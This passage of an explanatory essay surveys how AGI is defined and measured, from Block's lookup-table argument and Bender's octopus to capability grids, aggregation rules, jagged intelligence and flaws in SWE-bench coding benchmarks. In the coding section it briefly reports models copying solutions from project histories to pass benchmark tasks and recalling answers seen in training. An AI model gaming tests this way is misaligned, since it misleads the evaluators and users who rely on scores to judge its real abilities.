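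The three critics also report that people often withheld firm judgement when the evidence was thin, while the models remained confident. The direct comparison is a poor test of this because everyone had to choose between two verdicts. The original article cautiously concludes that the models "may rely" on associations instead of reasoning from context. Writing for general readers in Scientific American, the same research group says that models often match people for reasons that "bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The experiment supports the more cautious claim, but only for the models tested, which are now several generations old.

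### A table of stored answers

The argument that no behaviour can define intelligence has a much older and purer form, which the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described in 1956 and the philosopher Ned Block developed in 1981. Suppose a Turing test lasts an hour. An interrogator can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Imagine that programmers write down every possible opening remark with a sensible reply to each, then do the same for every remark that could follow, until the hour is filled. During the test, the machine finds the entry that matches the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

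A machine that looks up its replies in a table would converse as sensibly as the people who wrote the table, but few would call it intelligent, because those people did all the thinking. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block directs this argument against an improved version of the Turing test, which defines conversational intelligence as the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Under this definition, a machine doesn't qualify just because the interrogator happened to ask easy questions. The table-driven machine still meets the definition for a conversation of fixed length, so Block concludes that intelligence also depends on the internal processing that produces the behaviour.

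Block accepts that a system could be intelligent without processing information as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy, and then turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny them intelligence for that reason. His argument shows that some internal processes don't amount to intelligence, but it doesn't establish which ones do.

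One reply is that nobody could build the table. If the interrogator has only ten possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts 100 turns, the table needs about 10<sup>100</sup> entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. GPT-3, an early LLM, had about 175 billion adjustable numbers. A network of that size cannot contain a separate answer for every question people might ask. When it answers a new question correctly, it must have worked out the answer in some way from what it learned, which a table can't do for a question its writers left out.

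Maudlin answered this at Daily Nous. He accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe but thinks its size doesn't matter, because the example is meant to show that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour. That leaves open how large such a system has to be. He thinks LLMs now show that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe.

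The first half of Maudlin's answer succeeds, because a definition has to cover possible cases as well as practical ones, and the table is a possible case. The second half assumes the point in dispute. We know the table is unintelligent because we know people worked out every reply beforehand, but nobody did that for an LLM's replies to new questions. One can therefore agree with Maudlin that behaviour doesn't define intelligence and still treat good answers to new questions as strong evidence of it.

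The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects even the first half. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the table's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A table finished last year, for instance, could not respond sensibly to questions about this morning's news unless its writers had also covered every possible future.

If Block is right, researchers need to look inside the models, and they have begun to do so. One contributor to Leiter Reports, who has co-written reviews of this work, points to circuits in LLMs, which are groups of connected parts that carry out identifiable procedures. One kind helps a model continue a pattern that first appears in the prompt. The contributor says it would be very strained to describe such cases as filling gaps between stored examples. This is evidence against comparing LLMs to a lookup table,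 but it doesn't establish that the procedures add up to general intelligence. The contributor thinks models have mastered some parts of human intelligence and barely started on others.

### What the construction of a system changes

Maudlin's comparison with imitation fruit supports a more moderate argument, that behaviour is evidence of intelligence but the strength of that evidence depends on what produced the behaviour. He also compares a person who answers unaided with one who has a phone. Their answers might be identical, yet we would think less of the second person's performance. He would also be more willing to credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a present-day computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved, while a large team of engineers built the computer.

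In probability theory, evidence favours a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a person or machine that understands the law gives a fluent answer to a legal question 90% of the time. If an unaided person without that understanding would do so 1% of the time, a fluent answer multiplies the odds that a person understands the law by 90. A system trained on thousands of similar answers might produce one 45% of the time without any understanding, in which case the same answer only doubles the odds. These figures are invented, but they show how the same rule can give different results for a person and a machine. If the question resembles nothing in the training data, a system without understanding is less likely to answer it fluently, so a fluent answer is stronger evidence of understanding.

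The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci takes the asymmetry further in *AI and the human mind* (2026), another letter to *Nature*. He objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as equally mysterious black boxes. He says we don't fully know how human minds work, but we do know that LLMs predict text by statistical optimisation. He argues that this mechanism completely explains their behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

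Explaining how a system works doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. If it did, no computer could ever be intelligent, because a mechanism accounts for everything a computer does. A complete account of the brain would likewise show that people aren't intelligent. The physics of a calculator fully explains why it displays 12, but the calculator has still added 7 and 5. Vannacci's word "prediction" also describes the task that shaped the network, without specifying which procedures the network acquired to do it.

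### Words without the world

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. She and Alexander Koller set out the argument in 2020. They define form as the visible words, and meaning as the relation between those words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. On their account, text contains only form, so a system trained on text alone has nothing to connect the words to.

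In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, though it has never seen the objects they describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

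This story contains both of the claims that critics conflate. The first, about performance, is that a system that learns from form alone will fail when somebody needs help in a new situation. The evidence so far is against it, since people now routinely get usable advice from LLMs about circumstances they have just described. The second, about meaning, is compatible with that success, because Bender can say that the advice has meaning only for the person who reads it. This second claim applies less directly to current systems, which don't train on text alone.

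Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, gives a more practical version of this argument. Judges sometimes decide cases for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions. A model trained on the opinions doesn't learn those reasons, so it decides cases more like a law student than a judge. Another contributor replied that this sounds like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The distinction is fair, because a bright student who had read only the same material would make the same mistake. But whatever causes the mistake, a lawyer who relies on the prediction could lose the case.

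### Tests made for people

Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that a test made for people relies on assumptions about people, for example that the candidate hasn't memorised thousands of books and much of the internet. That assumption doesn't hold for an LLM, which would help explain why its exam results can be a poor guide to how well it does related work. Her objection doesn't depend on any theory of meaning.

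She describes several ways in which a score can mislead. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. A model can also reach a correct answer for a bad reason. Researchers in 2018 described a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions beside one. In a study at Apple, models did substantially worse on simple arithmetic problems when the researchers added irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average.

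These examples involve older systems, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes, but Mitchell's method doesn't depend on whether they do. Psychologists who study babies and animals can't assume that a correct response means what it would mean in an adult, so they design control experiments to rule out simpler explanations. Mitchell wants AI researchers to do the same. Better evidence could resolve her doubts, unlike Vannacci's.

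### The charge of a double standard

Defenders of the models reply that critics demand more of machines than of people. Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, makes this argument most fully in *The Mimicry Trap*. He describes a recurring pattern in which observers accept that a performance was good and then dismiss it as imitation because of who or what produced it. One of his examples is the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African poet in eighteenth-century Boston. Another is an experiment in which bumblebees watched a trained bee roll a distant ball to a target for sugar. The observers then rolled the nearest ball instead, so they had not simply copied what they saw. In his account, sceptics still insisted that insects only follow simple rules.

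He adds that the comparison often makes people look better than they are, because much human thinking relies on shortcuts and pattern matching that would sound unimpressive in a machine. The volunteers who judged Italian news outlets are a good example.

Critics can answer that people and models can be treated fairly and still receive different verdicts. Maudlin applies his rule to people too, as the phone example shows, and Mitchell demands the same controls for babies and animals as for machines. But fairness does require that an objection to a model count equally against a person with the same failing. An invented court case shouldn't be taken to prove that a model lacks intelligence but that a lawyer was merely careless, unless their patterns of errors differ.

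Gilestro's best contribution is to ask sceptics at what point they would concede if models kept improving until they matched or exceeded human experts on new tasks. He wants them to specify in advance a test that someone could run and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. He accepts that scepticism about benchmarks, bodies or agency can meet these conditions.

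Vannacci's criterion fails because no result from any machine could satisfy it. Maudlin's position is harder to classify. Results alone wouldn't persuade him, but he might accept evidence that a model produces its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours. He also says we don't understand how we produce our own answers, so nobody can specify that test yet.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues come closest to an answer, at least in the part of their argument about performance. They ask for reliability under uncertainty, resistance to systematic failure, and transfer between domains without special tuning. Researchers can measure all three, but there is no pass mark. Setting one fairly would mean giving people the same unfamiliar and reworded tasks to see how often they fail.

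## How breadth and depth are defined and combined

Whether a model counts as AGI depends on three choices: which tasks matter, which people set the standard, and how far strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. People who choose differently can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is AGI. Most published definitions combine breadth and depth, but in very different ways. Breadth is how many different kinds of task a system can do, and depth is how well it does a task within one field, including the hard and unusual cases.

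### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In this definition, breadth is the range of work people pay for, and depth is outperforming the people who do it. The autonomy requirement also excludes Chen and colleagues' Oracle of Delphi, which answers questions well but only when asked.

The charter's definition doesn't specify how to measure "most". A programmer and a cook count equally if we measure by jobs, but the programmer usually counts for more if we measure by wages. Cooking a family dinner is unpaid, so it doesn't count, although cooking the same dinner in a restaurant might. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no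 clear economic value. They add that a system creates economic value only once somebody deploys it, which legal or ethical objections could prevent even if the system could do the job. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. They suspect OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company shut its robotics division in 2021.

Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the definition to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. He thinks the models of early 2026 clearly fell short of that. But Dean Ball considered an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to be basically AGI, or at least to meet OpenAI's definition, according to Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra disagreed because Opus 4.5 couldn't do some useful mental work that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine.

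### A grid of levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure depth and breadth separately. Their grid has two columns for breadth, narrow and general, and five levels of depth, or performance, above ordinary software.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
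| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | IBM's Watson | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults does at least as well as half the people who have the skill. Leaving out people without the skill makes a large difference. A model that wrote better contracts than 95% of adults could, but worse ones than 70% of lawyers, would count as an expert compared with all adults but not even as competent compared with lawyers. Todd defends the comparison with skilled people, arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people chosen at random.

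The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, so it includes giving cooking advice but not cooking itself, although physical ability would make a system more general. It also includes metacognitive tasks, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

A system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading models "competent" at short essays and simple programs but only "emerging" at most other tasks, so they rated the models "emerging AGI" overall. According to Todd, a 2025 update kept that rating. These ratings are the researchers' own estimates, because the grid needs a broad benchmark that they did not try to build.

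The grid helps locate other definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim at the emerging level, most older ideas of AGI at the competent level, and OpenAI's charter closest to the exceptional level. Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who thinks it is still far away may simply be referring to different levels.

The word "most" is again the weak point. Morris and colleagues expect the necessary share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too. Yet they also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at some level. If a handful of such tasks will do, the real threshold is close to 100% of ordinary tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another criticism, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that two columns make generality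 a yes-or-no property. They instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how diverse those tasks are.

### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing every task by testing the abilities that tasks draw on. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Gary Marcus, so at least one prominent critic of the models accepts that a definition based on performance is worth having.

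The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence. Psychologists gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten of these abilities and made each worth up to 10 percentage points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
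|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, which means that neither could reliably summarise, for example, a novel draft that a user had shown it the day before. In retrieval, both got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. Both also scored low on speed, even though they write faster than anyone can type. They got full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for the seven other speed tests, several of which require images, sound or a mouse.

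The official website for *A Definition of AGI* lists scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for newer models. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but leave people to grade systems themselves, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a good harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

Good results in coding or law would barely affect the total. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure general abilities instead of professional know-how, and they warn that the score doesn't directly predict which work AI can automate. A system could in principle score 100% without knowing enough law to practise, just as a well-educated adult can. Conversely, a model with no lasting memory can write a good contract if its harness supplies all the relevant documents. The researchers call this a "capability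 contortion". They think such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality and fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten abilities leave out six physical or sensory ones in the underlying theory of human intelligence, including touch, smell and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability, so a system without a body could score at most 50%. Starting from an established theory therefore doesn't settle whether a model counts as AGI, because someone still has to decide how to weight the abilities and combine the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point.

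Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% in total and zero on storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a later Google DeepMind team that again includes Legg and Morris, gives no total. It lists its own ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and proposes reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms on each.

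The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who would take the same tests as the model, under the same conditions and with the same tools. That is a sensible standard for memory or attention, but a low one for legal work, where the earlier grid would have compared the model with lawyers. The proposal is still only a plan. Its three profiles are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

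### One profile, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much the method of combining scores matters. Suppose a score of 1 is the level of a good practitioner and the bar for AGI is 0.65. One model scores 0.9 in coding, 0.9 in cooking advice, 0.8 in law and 0.2 in running a business. A second model scores 0.65 in all four.

| Rule | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by four | 0.70 | 0.65 |
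| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the fourth root | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The even model passes under all three rules, while the uneven model passes only under the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean also ranks the uneven model higher, because its extra points in coding, cooking advice and law outweigh its weakness in business. If a system has to pass "most" tasks, the uneven model qualifies when "most" means more than half but not when it means 90%.

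Changing the list of tasks has an even larger effect. Without the business task, the uneven model's lowest score is 0.8 and it passes under every rule in the table. If we add cooking a meal by hand and the model scores zero on it, its arithmetic mean falls to 0.56 and it fails under every rule.

The right rule depends on whether the tasks are separate jobs or parts of one project. If each score is the chance of succeeding at a task, and four customers each bring one of the tasks, the uneven model satisfies 2.8 of them on average and the even one 2.6. But if one project needs all four tasks to succeed, and the chances are independent, the uneven model completes it 13% of the time and the even model 18%. An average therefore suits separate jobs, while a rule that penalizes low scores suits a project in which every part has to work. Since "general intelligence" doesn't name a particular job,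 the term alone doesn't determine which rule to use.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) tries to avoid choosing a single rule. He uses the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and then undoes the power. Lowering *p* gives weak scores more influence. The formula becomes the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the geometric mean when *p* is 0, and it approaches the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. Fourati's final score averages the results for every *p* between −1 and 1. The invented uneven model gets just under 0.60 and would fail.

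When Fourati applied this method to the ten abilities, GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the total in the table.) He argues that the stricter score reflects general intelligence better because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning requires working memory, for instance, and learning requires lasting memory. Fixing the worst weakness also raises the score much more under a strict rule. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% would add three points to the arithmetic mean but lift the geometric mean from 16% to more than 50%.

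The method is fragile because the 16% depends heavily on how it handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If he had used one hundredth, the geometric mean would have been about 39% for the same model. He also supports his 24% by citing the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 18% and 10%. But these percentages measure different things, so their closeness does little to confirm his figure.

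Another difficulty with strict rules is that the result depends on how finely we divide an ability. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning about new problems averages five skills, including a zero for working out unstated rules from feedback. Fourati finds that a weighted geometric mean of the five would be 19%. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similarly strict scheme, in which a system has to pass every family of abilities and is judged on its worst result in each. Well-educated adults would also struggle if a single zero meant failing, since Hendrycks and colleagues test both calculus and keeping a musical beat, and plenty of such adults can't do one or the other.

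### Definitions without a human standard

Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence leaves people out of the comparison. Its formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the system and Υ(π) is its intelligence. The letter μ stands for one environment, such as a game, and E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the system's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment.

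V measures depth, and the sum over E supplies breadth. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of each environment, so one that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about a millionth. A realistic law office would take an enormous program to describe, so its weight is practically zero. The formula is also compensatory, since success in one environment can offset failure in another. It states precisely what "achieving goals in many environments" could mean, but it is almost no help in judging whether a model can draft a contract.

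Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, keep the idea of averaging over many tasks but make it usable. Their basic measure of generality is a system's expected performance on a task drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses, so the tester decides how common each task is. They also point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones, a difference that matters greatly to anyone relying on them.

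They therefore plot success against difficulty and treat a system as more general if its successes are less spread out along the difficulty scale, as when it handles the easy tasks and its success rate then falls consistently as tasks get harder. This measure comes close to capturing what people find strange about LLMs, which can solve an olympiad problem and then fail at something a child could do. It can't replace a measure of ability, though, because a system that did only easy tasks would have a smaller spread than one that did both easy and hard tasks, and so would count as more general.

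François Chollet's 2019 definition treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that benchmarks instead measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. Suppose two systems reach 0.8 in law, one after studying 50 cases and the other after five million. They have the same skill, but if they started with the same knowledge, the system that needed 50 cases is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A child who can do none of the four tasks could therefore be more intelligent than a model that does all of them perfectly.

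The definition is hard to apply fairly to an LLM because it isn't obvious what counts as experience. If all its training counts, the model needed far more text than any person could read, but if only the examples in the prompt count, it sometimes learns a new task from two or three. People also start with knowledge that comes from evolution rather than their own experience. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that require only very basic prior knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, and this approach led to the ARC-AGI tests.

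### Jagged AGI

The description of AI as jagged goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the word.

Ethan Mollick's verdict that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI is the best-known version of the intermediate position. His definition requires a model to match most experts at most tasks. In One Useful Thing, he tests the model on projects from several fields, including starting a business. For one project, he asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941. Fable produced a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, and neither Mollick nor the other AI systems he used to check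 it found major errors.

The first version of the site was a fifteen-week course with tests, accurate but joyless. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, he got a childish game in which the user had to ring bells. Fable fixed each of these problems within minutes, but Mollick had to point them out. It also wrote a research paper on whether the fee for registering a company affects how many people start one. Mollick thought the design was clever and, on a first read, the work was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper was 182 pages long because the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. He considered it unpublishable as it stood, and no person had fully checked the results.

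The unevenness in these examples is within single tasks, so scores for whole fields would not show it. The same paper can be excellent in its design and poor in its editing, and whether the model should get a high score then depends on whether an editor is available to finish the job. Mollick's "almost" also suggests that he was applying a stricter rule than his definition requires, because a system can fall behind experts in important parts of many tasks and still match them on most tasks overall. He isn't sure how much of the fault was the model's and how much was his own for not explaining what he wanted. The trials had no blind grading and no group of experts doing the same projects, so they can't show what percentile Fable reached.

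Todd accepts much of the same picture but concludes that the models are not AGI. He says the models of early 2026 were superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but worse than almost anyone at managing work that lasts more than a few days, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. They were also easy to scam and poor at learning from long experience. Some people reply that the underlying model is already intelligent enough and only lacks the right harness. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the model itself, and that if the right harness hasn't been built, AGI doesn't exist yet. His examples are older than Mollick's, so they don't settle whether Fable 5.2 is AGI.

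Mollick and Todd disagree more about what the term "AGI" is for than about what the models can do. Mollick uses it to convey how capable the models have become. Todd wants to reserve it for a system that could act as an independent worker, because he expects such a system to have far larger effects than a tool that makes workers more productive. He worries that if people hear AGI is already here and see little change, they will be unprepared for a system that can work independently.

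### Whether people are jagged too

One of the results Burnell and colleagues describe in their proposal is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Half of people are above the median in any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A person can clearly fail this test and still have general intelligence, since many brilliant people are hopeless at something ordinary.

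Scoring by human percentile also makes people's abilities look more even than they are. A percentile compares someone with other people, so a typical person gets a middling score in every field, however hard the tasks are. If people were scored against LLMs instead, their abilities would look very uneven, because they are far better than LLMs at folding laundry and far worse at recalling facts in 50 languages.

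Some people with brain injuries can no longer form lasting memories. This severe disability would make many jobs impossible, but we don't conclude that these people lack general intelligence. Similarly, the zero that GPT-4 and GPT-5 got for storing memories doesn't show on its own that they were not intelligent, though it is a good reason not to give either model a job that depends on remembering what happened last week.

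In these respects people and models differ in degree, though the difference may be large. They differ more clearly in how predictable their failures are. We know roughly what people find difficult, and someone who can manage a complicated lawsuit can almost always organise a filing cabinet. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* argues that what is new about AI is that its failures are often local and opaque, not that it is imperfect. For instance, it is hard to tell in advance which change of wording will turn success into failure. A system can therefore be very good on average and still be difficult to use. Better testing could show people where many of the gaps are, but each new model may have different ones.

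### Doubts about the question

*Turing cycles* concludes that asking whether AI has human-level intelligence is a mistake, because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", not a single thing. It also warns that twentieth-century intelligence testing tempted people to treat a score as a real quantity inside a person. On this view, AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another.

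*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar objection, that AGI is not a coherent threshold because there is no single scale to follow and no agreed way to combine fields. It replies that if AGI means doing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition is still clear for a jagged system, which has not met it yet. But this definition makes progress hard to judge, because a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%.

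The reply succeeds because any definition that specifies the tasks, the people and the rule makes the question answerable in principle, and we don't have to choose the strictest one. But *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists definitions that range from reliability comparable to a human's to beating the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, so the yes-or-no question is badly posed unless someone says which definition applies. Even then, a yes-or-no answer discards information, since the even and uneven models in the worked example can both pass despite needing very different supervision.

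In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes replacing the term "AGI" with a more concrete milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power plants, mine materials and manufacture chips. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She finds the milestone easier to forecast than phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks", which people interpret in very different ways.

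Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, because systems that could run a power plant wouldn't count if companies still employed people to do it. Morris and colleagues excluded deployment from their definition so that it would measure what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Cotra accepts the dependence because she expects AI companies to automate their own production as soon as they can. She also admits that, for a period, nobody may be able to tell whether the remaining human workers are still essential, so even this milestone could be hard to date precisely.

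Todd prefers several smaller milestones, including AI that can automate coding, AI research, or most economically important remote work. These are closer to decisions people have to make now. A law firm that wants to know whether a model can draft its briefs needs to know how well the model does legal work, how often it fails, and whether anyone would notice the failures. A forecast about robots mining quartz would not help the firm, nor would an average score that includes cooking advice.

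## Coding: what models can do and which errors persist

Of the four fields, programming gives the clearest evidence of how well models work and how often they fail, because a computer can check much of the result. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench (2023), takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, a message reporting a bug or requesting a change, that a programmer has already resolved. The model receives the issue and the repository (all the project's files) as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits to the code.

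Hidden tests then decide whether the patch succeeds, and nobody reads the code. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch must pass all of them to count.

### Errors in the tests

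In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and kept the 500 that seemed fair. AI companies routinely reported their scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One issue was a request for a tool to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code, but the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a model that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked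 for work beyond what the issue described. One issue described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs.

The 138 tasks were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the flawed ones among them make up about 16% of the whole. If all the other tasks were sound, a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84%. Most of the gap between 80.9% and 100% could therefore have been due to grading errors.

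Scores were also too high in places because models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the issue alone. For one of these tasks, the tests required a setting with a particular name, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling that name from the project's later release notes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and official fix when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI has an interest in how people count its models' failures, but it published examples that others can check. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also marks it as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

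OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers reviewed each of the same tasks, and they put the number at 249 (34.1%). They found overly strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass.

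If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed some of them. It scored 80.3%, but only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so it passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes but probably not all, since OpenAI's own process identified weak tests as the problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark. Models may have passed other broken tasks by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

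### Patches that pass but that maintainers reject

Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, may reject a patch even if it passes every test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, mixed with 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches were written by humans.

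The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how subjective the decision is. METR therefore scaled the models' results so that 68% counted as a full score. After this adjustment, the rate at which maintainers would accept the models' patches was still on average 24 percentage points lower than the rate at which the patches passed the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed. The result was similar when a patch only had to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

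Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The newer Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code by this standard than the Anthropic models.

The "half" figure no longer describes the best systems, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could remove many of the problems. The result does show that automated tests miss a large class of faults, including bugs as well as questions of taste.

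METR also checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a good patch. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI examined only tasks that a fairly strong model kept failing, and faulty tests will be far more common among those.

### How METR measures a time horizon

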